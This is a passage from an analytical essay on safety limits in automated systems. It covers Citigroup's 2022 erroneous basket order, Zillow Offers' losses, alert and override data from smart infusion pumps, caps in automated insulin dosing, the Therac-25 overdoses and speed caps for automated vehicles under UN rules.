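The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value but only 58 of its 349 orders. Each block cancelled only the order that exceeded it, as if the orders were unrelated, although they all came from one instruction. Ordinary orders rarely approach these limits, so when 58 orders from one basket exceed them, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the whole basket. Citigroup could have treated the first few blocks as a sign of malfunction and stopped all the orders.

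Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of the remaining $189 billion because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day in line with normal trading volumes, to get an average price. Nobody meant the algorithm as a safety measure, but it slowed the erroneous sales and gave people time to react. The suspensions also helped. Even so, a broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

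### The people who were watching

Citigroup had two teams whose work included monitoring trades in real time. The team directly responsible was on scheduled leave and had handed its duties to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order. Within seconds of the order, the system sent that desk 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. The desk didn't escalate them. Its staff were busy with clients who wanted to know why the market was falling, and they phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out.

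The other team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so its staff could see only eight. They emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. When nobody answered, they waited four hours before following up.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07, when a risk screen showed Citigroup $800 million short in shares instead of about $1.1 billion long. The short position was growing quickly, and the trader cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts. The same trader had dismissed 646 soft warnings at 08:56. The figure on the risk screen was probably easier to act on because it was a single number that contradicted something specific the trader expected to see.

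### How Citigroup had set its limits

The main hard limit on value was $2 billion for each stock in a basket. The mistaken orders averaged about $1.27 billion ($444 billion divided by 349), so a typical one was well within the limit. The trader's intended orders would have averaged about $166,000. The limit was about 12,000 times that average, while the mistake made each order about 7,700 times too large.

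The orders varied widely in size because a large company makes up far more of an index than a small one. With an error of that size, the $2 billion limit could stop only orders that should have been worth more than about $260,000. The hard blocks stopped 58 orders, which averaged $4.3 billion, but let through the small and medium-sized orders that made up most of the basket.

Citigroup changed several limits within two weeks.

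| Limit | On 2 May 2022 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on the value of each stock's order | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Hard limit on the value of the whole basket | None | $4 billion |
| Hard limit on each order as a share of the stock's average daily trading, for orders sent to an algorithm | None | 95% |
| Price change that suspends trading in a stock | 15% | 5% |

Cutting the limit for each stock to $250 million would not have been enough without a limit on the total, which was also the problem with the lender's 2,000 loans. In the same accident, the lower limit would have stopped any order meant to be worth more than about $33,000. But up to 291 orders could still have passed at just under $250 million each, for a total of as much as $73 billion.

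The basket limit, which the FCA calls the primary control against mistakes in the size of a basket, would have cancelled every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London in the nine years since. A daily-volume limit would also have stopped every order. Citigroup already applied one to London orders that went to exchanges without passing through its algorithms, but not to these.

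A $4 billion basket limit is still loose. A trader who meant to sell $58 million could mistakenly enter $3.9 billion, nearly three times what Citigroup sold that morning, without reaching the limit. Spread over 349 stocks, the orders would average about $11 million, far below the new limit for each stock, so mainly the daily-volume limit would be left to stop them. Citigroup can't lower the basket limit very far, though, because the client's trade that morning was worth about $1 billion and the desk needs room for correct large orders.

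Comparing each order with the client's trade would be more precise than a fixed cap, because the limit would adjust to each order instead of having to allow for the largest legitimate one. The trader was selling shares to offset a position of about $1 billion, so a sale of $3.9 billion could not have been right. Checking that Knight's router never buys more than the customer ordered is the same idea. The comparison depends on someone recording the client's trade correctly, so a fixed cap is still useful as a backup.

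Citigroup raised the price limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. As with MCAS, people had a reason to raise the limit, but nobody was responsible for lowering it again, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident. The limit suspended only eight orders on 2 May. Both regulators conclude that Citigroup would have sold less if it had still been 5%.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that traders on another Citigroup desk changed maximum order values about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the bank's policy required. Only 31 of the changes raised a maximum, so most may have been harmless, but the traders didn't know they needed approval.

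Another Citigroup incident closely resembled Knight's. In January 2021, the bank asked its programmers to switch off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug also switched off the router's check for duplicate orders. Nobody noticed for four months because the disabled check sent no alerts. In May, the router sent about 600 orders a second for one stock, more than a million in all, until the exchange spotted them and Citigroup's staff cancelled the order by hand.

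Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time and never ran a test that traced a mistaken order from entry to exchange. Such a test could have revealed that London's baskets had no total limit. The two British regulators fined the company about £62 million in total. In the same month, BaFin (2024), the German financial regulator, fined another Citigroup company almost €13 million for lacking effective trading limits.

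### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow, the property company in the O'Reilly chapter's example, bought homes through its Zillow Offers business, renovated them and resold them. After it phased out the experts who vetted its algorithm's offers, it made thousands of modest errors, whereas Knight and Citigroup each made one sudden, enormous error.

The usual figure for the damage, more than $500 million, is partly a forecast. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter of 2021, and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. Most of the fourth-quarter loss was on homes that Zillow had agreed to buy but hadn't bought yet, so it probably couldn't avoid that loss. Zillow held about 9,800 homes and had another 8,200 under contract, according to the property news site RISMedia (2021), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

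Zillow's home purchases had grown quickly. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint* gives 3,800 purchases for the second quarter, which would mean purchases rose to about two and a half times that number. That source is less reliable, since it puts third-quarter purchases at only around 8,000.

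Zillow's third-quarter write-down was about $31,400 for each home bought. The homes were worth roughly $400,000 each, based on a report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that the company was offering about 7,000 of them to investors for $2.8 billion. Zillow had therefore overestimated resale values by about 8%. A sensible cap on the price of a single home would not catch an error of that size, and neither would a rule that sent only expensive homes to an expert.

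A cap on the number of homes would have reduced the loss. If Zillow had bought 3,800 homes in the third quarter and made the same average error, it would have written down about $119 million. The cap would have needed to include homes under contract, because Zillow was already committed to buying them. Knight made a related mistake. Its position limits for some trading groups did not count orders that had been sent but not yet filled.

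But a tight cap might have defeated the purpose of the business. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes a letter to shareholders in which Zillow said that buying homes would become consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would need too much capital. If that is right, any cap low enough to make the algorithm's errors affordable would also have kept the business unprofitable. A lender in that position could hire more loan officers, and Zillow could have kept its experts, but both would cost money and take time.

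Removing even a tenth of the average overpayment would have saved about $3,100 a home, probably more than an expert review costs. However, experts help most when an algorithm misses something about a particular house, such as a damp basement. If the algorithm was too optimistic about the whole market, experts who had watched prices rise for a year might have been too optimistic as well. The public figures don't separate these two kinds of error, so they don't show how much of the loss experts would have prevented.

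Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said their unpredictability "far exceeds what we anticipated". The company's letter, quoted by WRAL TechWire, said it had meant to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". In other words, it had planned to earn a margin by buying and reselling quickly, but ended up betting on future prices. This explanation is plausible, although executives also have a reason to blame the market rather than their own decisions.

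Zillow also lacked workers. Krechevsky (2021), in *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, reported that the homes business had third-quarter revenue of $1.2 billion, against an expected $1.45 billion, mainly because the company couldn't renovate and resell homes fast enough. The worker shortage explains the backlog better than it explains the write-down, which Zillow attributed to paying more for homes than it now expected to receive. But the two are connected, because a home that takes six months to resell instead of three requires a price forecast twice as far ahead, and that forecast will usually be worse.

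The pricing errors seem to have been the main cause of the write-down, and the rapid growth in purchases made those errors expensive. The loss of expert review may also have contributed.

### What case reports leave out

Limits that work are rarely documented. These cases became public because regulators punished Knight and Citigroup, and Zillow had to tell its shareholders about a large loss. If Citigroup's London desk had had New York's basket limit, the software would have cancelled the order at 08:56, the trader would have re-entered it correctly, and the public would probably never have heard of it.

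Case reports can't show how often a type of limit works, because they leave out the errors that the limit stopped. If three large errors got through, there may have been only three and the limit never worked, or there may have been 3,000 and the limit stopped 99.9% of them. The reports would look the same in both cases. Collecting more of them wouldn't help unless someone also counted the stopped errors.

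Banks keep some records of errors that ended harmlessly, but outsiders seldom see them. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprint of a *Financial Times* investigation. An employee had to enter the payment on a rarely used backup screen whose amount field already contained 15 zeros, and didn't delete them. A second employee, assigned to check the payment, approved it. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed the transaction. No money left Citigroup, and the error became public ten months later only because journalists saw an internal account.

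Two checkers at Citigroup missed an amount larger than any country's annual output. This case doesn't settle whether human review works, because nobody knows how many wrong payments the same checkers caught that year. Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped the money from leaving the bank. That may be true, but the error didn't test those controls because the entry was between two internal accounts.

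The same investigation found that Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023, meaning cases where the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. Former regulators and risk managers told the newspaper that errors of this size were unusual at American banks. But banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so no comprehensive public data exist for comparison. Fortune (2025) repeats the 2024 count from the same investigation, so it isn't independent confirmation. Even a full count of near misses would leave out payments that a hard limit blocked before processing.

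Case reports also contain little information about the legitimate business that limits delay or block. Regulators investigate after a loss, when a missing limit looks like an obvious omission. They would never penalize a firm for setting its limits too low and turning away good business for ten years. Judging New York's $4 billion limit would require knowing how many legitimate baskets it had delayed since 2013, as well as how many mistakes it had stopped.

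A single case can still show how a failure happened, and sometimes what would have prevented it. For example, a working $4 billion limit would have blocked a $444 billion basket. The equivalent claim about Zillow's experts is much weaker, because it depends on how people would have judged thousands of houses. Measuring how often limits and reviewers succeed requires a record of every intervention, including those where nothing was wrong.

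## What the logs of medical dose limits show

A hospital infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse enters. "Smart" pumps, which most American hospitals use, also compare the dose with the hospital's own list of drugs and dose limits, called a drug library. The pump logs each time a nurse reaches a limit and what the nurse does next.

### One mistyped dose

Suppose a doctor orders 2 milligrams an hour of midazolam, a sedative, and the nurse types 20. The hospital's library has a soft limit of 10 and a hard limit of 15, so the pump rejects the dose and the nurse has to enter another. If the doctor had ordered 1.2 and the nurse had typed 12, the same mistake would have exceeded only the soft limit. The pump would have displayed a warning, and if the nurse had confirmed the dose, the patient would have received ten times the amount ordered. An order of 0.8 typed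 as 8 would have produced no warning.

A smart pump cannot compare a dose with the doctor's order unless the hospital has connected it to the prescribing system. Otherwise, it can only check whether the dose is plausible for some patient. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the plan for a British study, cites a survey by Husch and colleagues of a hospital with ordinary pumps. They found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug, and estimated that unconnected smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

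The nurse can also get around the hard limit by not using the pump's drug library. In "basic mode", the pump runs at whatever rate the nurse enters, without dose limits. Pharmacy Purchasing & Products' *Safety First* gives a reason to allow this: in an emergency, a patient may need a drug such as norepinephrine at a very high initial rate.

### What the pumps recorded

Employees of Baxter, a pump manufacturer, conducted the largest of these log studies. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps produced about one alert for every three infusions that used the library. Staff overrode 93% of soft-limit warnings and 98% of the warnings that appear when someone changes a rate by more than a set percentage.

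Two smaller studies covered only intensive care. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) covered three years of continuous infusions in one unit for newborns. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covered 2023 at a hospital in Bogotá that was in its first year of monitoring the pumps.

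| | 90 institutions | Newborn unit | Bogotá hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infusions | 13.7 million | More than 370,000 | 35,738 |
| Share run in basic mode | 4% | 13% | 34% |
| Share of soft-limit warnings overridden | 93% | 79% (maximum doses only) | Not reported |
| Hard-limit blocks per 1,000 infusions using the library | 22 | 0.5 (maximum doses only) | 237 |

The last row varies by a factor of almost 500, which is too much to explain by staff in Bogotá being more careless than nurses in the newborn unit. The counts probably depend more on where each hospital set its limits and how its software counted attempts. The newborn unit's library, for example, had hard maximums for only 60% of its drugs and fluids. In Bogotá, the pumps recorded 735 hard-limit blocks for midazolam but only 591 infusions of it, so staff either retried repeatedly or often wanted more than the limit of 15 milligrams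 an hour. Some attempts do look like mistakes, such as one for midazolam at 200 milligrams an hour and another for noradrenaline at 350 times its limit.

It is wrong to treat every block as a prevented injury. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues claim that 76% of potential adverse events were prevented, but 76% is the share of hard-limit blocks on high-risk drugs that involved midazolam, fentanyl or noradrenaline. A review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cites a study by Ibarra-Pérez and colleagues in which pumps "averted" 36,942 deviations from safe limits in 124,229 infusion programmes. If each deviation had been a dangerous error, staff would have made nearly one for every three infusions.

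Hard limits also look better than soft ones partly because of how researchers classify alerts. Souza and colleagues call an alert a "good catch" if staff changed the infusion afterwards, and 68% of good catches came from hard limits. But they counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, even if a nurse then switched to basic mode and gave the same dose.

The best evidence that hard limits stop real errors comes from the newborn unit, where the pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum. Melton and colleagues examined 20 of them. Fifteen were real discrepancies, and the other five may have been nurses running the pump fast to fill its tubing. If those 20 were typical, the limits stopped about 120 errors in three years, or one every nine days. The errors in the log included misplaced decimal points and mix-ups between two drugs, with doses up to 29 times the maximum. Soft limits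 were useful there too. Nurses cancelled or changed 2,093 infusions after a high-dose warning, although many of the doses that set off these warnings were only 20% to 50% over the limit.

### When an override is right

An override rate of 93% doesn't measure how many errors staff missed. Suppose 5 of every 100 soft-limit warnings point to a real mistake. Staff change the infusion after about 7 of the 100, and those 7 could include all 5 mistakes or none of them. Souza and colleagues had no information about the patients, the drugs or the reasons for overrides, so their data fit both possibilities.

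In the newborn unit, many overrides were probably correct. One patient accounted for three-quarters of all alerts in one month, including all 415 for the painkiller hydromorphone. Melton and colleagues found that repeated alerts were concentrated among patients who needed far more than the usual dose, most often at the end of life. The pump could not record that a high dose was right for a particular patient, so it showed the same warning each time.

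Correct overrides can still cause harm later. People who see many warnings that require no action tend to respond to fewer warnings, an effect called alert fatigue. Citigroup's traders were used to dismissing pop-ups for similar reasons. Nurses in the newborn unit overrode 71% of alerts in 2014 and 76% in 2016, although the hospital had made no significant change to its limits. Melton and colleagues consider this a possible sign of fatigue but want a longer record before drawing a conclusion. They think alerts for doses below a soft minimum, which made up a third of the unit's alerts, have little potential to reduce harm.

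Hospitals can reduce the number of pointless warnings by adjusting the limits. *Optimizing smart pump technology by increasing critical safety alerts* describes how an American hospital group plotted its alerts for each drug, identified those that were rarely meaningful and revised the limits. A hospital can also test its limits before it uses the pumps. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, researchers tested a newborn unit's planned limits against cases built from the hospital's own error reports. A lender could copy this inexpensive method, but the test cases can only include errors that someone noticed and reported.

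Looser limits also let more small errors through. None of the three log studies measured harm to patients, so they can't show which limit is best.

### Infusions outside the library

The 542,051 infusions that ran in basic mode at Souza's institutions are only 4% of the total, but they could include some of the worst errors. Nobody can tell from the alerts, because basic mode has no dose limits to trigger them.

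Staff often bypass the drug library for ordinary reasons. In the newborn unit, it included too few of the fluids that nurses used. *Intravenous smart pump drug library compliance*, an AHRQ PSNet summary of a study of 44 American hospitals, reports that staff used the library more where it had more profiles (separate sets of limits for different kinds of patient or ward). This suggests that staff are more willing to use limits that fit their work, though hospitals with more profiles may also be better run in general.

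Monitoring also seems to help. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review, describes a hospital that told pharmacists and nurses in real time about infusions outside the library. All six of its intensive care units reached full use of the library, while other departments bypassed it 34% of the time. The hospital also loosened some limits that it found too strict. Using the library more doesn't make its limits any better, however. Souza and colleagues found no significant difference in override rates between institutions that met the usual target of 95% use and those that didn't.

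### Caps on automated insulin

In all these cases, a nurse enters the dose and software checks it. Automated insulin delivery is closer to a lender's model, because software chooses the dose. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, but too much can kill them. A sensor measures their glucose about every five minutes, and the software adjusts a pump that they wear. The pump can deliver insulin continuously at a background rate (the basal rate) or in a single larger dose (a bolus).

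OpenAPS is a free design for people who build their own insulin-dosing system. Its original version limits the basal rate so that the patient can easily counteract it by eating fast-acting carbohydrates. The maximum is the lowest of three numbers: the pump's own limit, three times the highest rate scheduled for the day, and four times the rate scheduled for that moment.

Suppose a woman's pump has a limit of 5 units an hour, her highest scheduled rate is 1.2 and her current scheduled rate is 1. The software can deliver at most 3.6 units an hour. At night, when her scheduled rate falls to 0.6, the maximum drops to 2.4. If the software malfunctioned and ran at 3.6 while her scheduled rate was 1, she would receive 2.6 extra units an hour. If one unit covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, she would need about 26 grams an hour to offset the extra insulin, or roughly a large glass of orange juice.

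This is a much better way to choose a cap than picking a round number, because it starts from what someone can do after the system fails. But OpenAPS goes too far in claiming that the patient can "completely prevent" any bad outcome by eating, because she has to notice the problem first and the software also runs while she sleeps.

The original design also forbids the software from giving boluses. Insulin pumps limit the size of each bolus but generally not the number, so a program that repeated the command could deliver a fatal amount, much like the lender's 2,000 small loans. Repeating a basal rate command, by contrast, doesn't raise the rate. A later version does allow small boluses, each at most a third of the insulin the patient needs, so two controllers acting at once by mistake would still give her no more than two-thirds. When data are missing or conflict, the software returns to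 her scheduled rate, which is a safe fallback because it is her normal treatment.

Medtronic's MiniMed 780G is a commercial insulin delivery system with regulatory approval, according to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*. Its software can give up to 12 automatic corrections an hour and up to 8% of the user's total daily dose in 45 minutes, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. For someone who uses 40 units a day, that is 3.2 units. At that rate, a full day's corrections would total more than two and a half times the normal dose, so the cap can't be the only protection. The software also predicts whether a correction would push glucose too low within two hours.

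### When the insulin cap is too low

People's insulin needs differ too much for one cap to suit everyone. AAPS, an app related to OpenAPS, has a fixed maximum basal rate of 2 units an hour for children, 10 for adults and 25 during pregnancy. The same person's needs can also rise sharply during an illness or before a period. Ware, Wilinska and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* that automated systems often can't deliver enough insulin at such times because of preset limits. Users then give themselves extra insulin by hand and may take too much, so a cap meant to stop the software from giving an overdose can lead to a manual one.

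Some users of the MiniMed 780G may also try to get more insulin by entering more carbohydrate than they ate. Medtronic advises against this practice, which gives the software false information about meals. According to *Pump Settings*, another app, iAPS, cuts a dose back to the maximum without notifying the user, who might not realise that the cap caused a high reading.

The Cambridge system offers a "Boost" mode that increases automatic insulin delivery by about 35% for a period the user chooses. It still responds to glucose readings and turns off when glucose reaches the target. Ware and colleagues compared days with and without Boost for 76 people aged 1 to 80. Participants spent 3.2% of the time with low glucose on Boost days and 3.3% on other days.

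That is reassuring, but people chose when to use Boost and seem to have done so on days when their glucose was very high. Lows are probably less common on such days anyway, which could hide some harm from the extra insulin. The study also counted each day from midnight to midnight, so it would have counted a low at 2 a.m. after an evening Boost towards the next day.

### Therac-25

With OpenAPS, the pump itself ignores any command above its maximum rate, so this limit works even if the dosing software is faulty. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, lacked such a backup, and it gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Leveson and Turner pieced together the causes from lawsuits and government files. Some of the history is missing because, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, no authority officially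 investigated the accidents.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment required a beam current about 100 times stronger because a filter absorbed much of the beam. A turntable moved the filter into position, and if the strong beam came on while the filter was out of the way, the patient received an enormous dose. The turntable also carried the instruments that measured the dose, so putting it in the wrong position could cause both an overdose and a false reading of that overdose, which is another common-cause failure.

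An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), chose not to include all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries. The two machines show the effect of the same error with and without an independent limit, a direct comparison that few accidents allow.

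AECL was far too confident in its software. Its safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justification, and excluded programming errors. The company's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the rule of three, even 2,700 hours without a failure would show only that failures occurred no more than about once every 900 hours.

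The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped when it detected a problem, but after many faults the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key, up to five times. One therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose", so the operator tried four more times. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. Canada's radiation regulator then asked AECL to make such faults require a full reset, which would have turned a soft limit into a hard one. AECL instead reduced the permitted retries from five to three, and more overdoses followed.

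Leveson and Turner concluded that it was misleading to blame the Therac-25 accidents on a software error alone. They argued that complex software always has another bug, that fixing each one had not made the machine safe, and that engineers must make the whole system safe even when its software is wrong. They also stressed organisational and managerial causes. After the accidents, AECL added a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. In a later article, *The Therac-25*, Leveson warns that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

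### Loans and vehicles

Loan officers who can dismiss warnings could easily develop alert fatigue. If a soft limit produces 40 warnings a day and catches one real error a month, an officer will have to dismiss more than 800 false warnings for each real one. The lender could reduce the number of false warnings by setting separate limits for overdrafts, equipment loans and mortgages, as hospitals do for each drug. But hospitals can draw on medical knowledge of which doses are dangerous, while a lender has to rely much more on its own loss records.

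Bypasses also exist outside medicine. A loan officer may be able to enter a loan by hand, and a driver may be able to turn off an automated system. A firm that counts only the times its system reached a limit will miss these cases, so it should also record how often people work outside the system, as hospitals do with basic mode.

The override rates don't apply to automated lending or vehicles, because a trained clinician is already present for each dose, can look at the patient, and needs only a few seconds to answer a warning. When a lender's model approves a loan automatically, nobody is there to read a warning, and in a moving vehicle there may be no time to read one. A nurse who overrides a pump is also keeping a human decision despite a software warning, while a loan officer who approves a referred loan may be accepting the software's recommendation, which creates a risk of automation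 bias.

Automated insulin is a closer match for both, since software makes the decision and a cap limits it. But the patient gets a new glucose reading within minutes of a bad dose, while a lender may wait years to learn that a loan was a mistake.

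## Speed caps on vehicles

Automated cars and ordinary lorries can both have speed caps, but for different reasons. People who speed usually know they are speeding, and a limiter stops them. An automated car can follow the posted limit, so a cap below that limit guards against mistakes that nobody has found, such as a failure to recognise a stopped lorry.

Researchers have studied speed limiters for human drivers far more than speed caps on automated vehicles. Some of the evidence applies to both, because the physics of a crash and the queue behind a slow vehicle don't depend on who is driving. But limiter trials mostly measure how much less people speed, which matters little for software that already obeys the limit. People can also override a limiter, or drive faster on side streets to make up lost time.

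### Energy and stopping distance

A car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. Raising a cap from 60 to 130 km/h therefore multiplies the energy of a car travelling at the cap by about 4.7. The brakes must remove that energy to stop the car, and a collision releases whatever is left.

The range of the car's sensors sets a second bound. A car that travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a rate b needs this distance to stop:

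vt + v²/(2b)

Suppose an automated car reacts in half a second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and can detect a stopped lorry 46 metres ahead. At 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), it needs about 36 metres to stop, so it stops about 10 metres short of the lorry. At 130 km/h, it needs about 148 metres. It would hit the lorry at about 115 km/h, with more than three-quarters of its kinetic energy left.

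The same formula gives the highest speed at which a car can stop within its detection range S:

v = √(b²t² + 2bS) − bt

A car whose sensors have a range of 150 metres can stop within that distance from about 131 km/h on a dry road. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, that speed falls to about 103 km/h. A fixed cap of 130 km/h would be too high in the rain, so the car also needs software that slows it down when conditions worsen, and that software can make mistakes.

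### How UN Regulation 157 went from 60 to 130

UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. When the regulation came into force in January 2021, it limited these systems to 60 km/h, which made them useful mainly in traffic jams. Its drafters called this limit a first step, and the amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows 130 km/h.

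Germany proposed the increase in September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020), part of an online archive of vehicle rules, ten countries and the European Commission broadly supported it. Switzerland objected that it was already revising its traffic law on the basis of 60 km/h. Japan, Canada and the United States didn't support the proposal either, and referred to the UN's agreed priorities for work on automation.

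At that point, nobody could have had experience with cars approved under the regulation. Manufacturers had still sold very few of them by June 2022, when the UN forum adopted the change. Driving Vision News, a trade publication, reported that the change "builds on the experience in various countries" since 2020, but the session reports list technical safeguards rather than accident figures. The argument for 130 km/h seems to have been mainly that engineers could specify what a faster car must be able to do.

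One requirement for a higher maximum speed is a longer detection range. The regulation sets a minimum range for each maximum speed, assuming the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The range left after subtracting the braking distance determines how much time the car has to react.

| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Braking distance | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
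| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

The faster cars thus have about half as much time to spare, and they hit obstacles with far more energy. Half a second may be plenty for a computer, but it leaves less margin if a sensor detects an obstacle late. A French expert also pointed out that braking performance varies with the tyres, which owners replace during a car's life. The United Nations text requires the system to lower its speed when its actual detection range or braking falls short.

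Pedestrians have less protection above the old cap. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a person who walks across its path in plain view. At higher speeds, it only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". Pedestrians aren't allowed on these roads, but people sometimes get out of broken-down cars.

The amendment also requires a better fallback for when the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The car must stop itself, and a system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while doing so, presumably because stopping in a live lane is much more dangerous when other traffic is moving at 130 km/h.

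FEMA's *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), from the federation of European motorcyclists' associations, called for motorcycle safety to have the highest priority in automated lane changes. If the sensors detect nothing behind, the system must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. For a car travelling at 110 km/h, the regulation's formula then requires about 68 metres of clear road behind it. On a German motorway with no speed limit, a motorcycle might approach at 220 km/h, and the same formula would require about 198 metres. A 2025 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) would allow ordinary lane changes only on roads where the system can handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

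The cap is a hard limit only for the automated system. Pressing the accelerator can't push the system past its limits, but a driver who takes over can go as fast as the car allows.

### Permits for driverless fleets

California's regulators have put speed caps in individual companies' permits. In 2022, they let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 mph. In August 2023, they allowed paid rides at all hours and raised the cap to 35 mph.

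Cruise's cars had by then driven roughly three million miles without a driver. By the rule of three, even driving that far without a death would only rule out a death rate above about 100 per 100 million miles, around 90 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The regulators could reasonably expect low speeds to make deaths unlikely, but the cars had driven too few miles to confirm it.

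Two months later, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. California suspended the company's driverless permits. No practical speed cap would have prevented the dragging, because the software had misjudged the collision and the car was already moving slowly.

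Waymo has sometimes operated more cautiously than its permits required. By March 2024, California had allowed it to carry paying passengers without a driver at up to 65 mph, including on freeways, but the company opened freeway trips to the public only in November 2025. A company can set its own cap below the one in its permit.

### The new UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved rules for fully driverless systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations of their kind. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists one of them as number 185, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation covers the same subject. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft rules, says they rely on a "safety case" instead of a single performance figure. A safety case is a structured argument,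 backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and keep monitoring it after release. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that they need a company-wide system for managing safety.

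This lets a manufacturer match its speed limit to its sensors, and it avoids another two-year negotiation over one number. But it makes the regulator's job harder. An official can check in an afternoon whether a car exceeds 60 km/h, but a safety case may run to thousands of pages and still omit a failure nobody thought of. A manufacturer could include a fixed speed cap in its safety case to cover such failures. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

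### Driver assistance that exceeds the posted limit

Under Regulation 157, an active system must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. Driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise constantly, are less restricted in the United States because the driver is legally responsible for the car's speed.

Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023, partly because its Full Self-Driving software could respond inadequately to changes in the speed limit. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a faster mode called "Mad Max". Some owners reported that the mode exceeded posted limits, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked the company for information.

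The argument for modes that speed to match traffic is that a car doing 65 mph among cars doing 80 gets in the way. However, a car at 80 has about 50% more kinetic energy than one at 65, and a supervising driver who wants to keep up can press the accelerator herself. Software that speeds by default takes that decision away from her. The case for matching traffic would be stronger for a car with no driver, but its maker would then have to defend breaking the law on every trip.

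### Limiters on trucks

Lorries in the EU have had speed limiters since the 1990s, generally set to 90 km/h. In the United States, many trucking companies use them voluntarily, but no federal rule requires them. According to the trade magazine FleetOwner, an early federal report called the benefits of a mandate "questionable" and estimated that it would prevent about 30 deaths a year. In 2006, the American Trucking Associations and others asked for a 68 mph cap.

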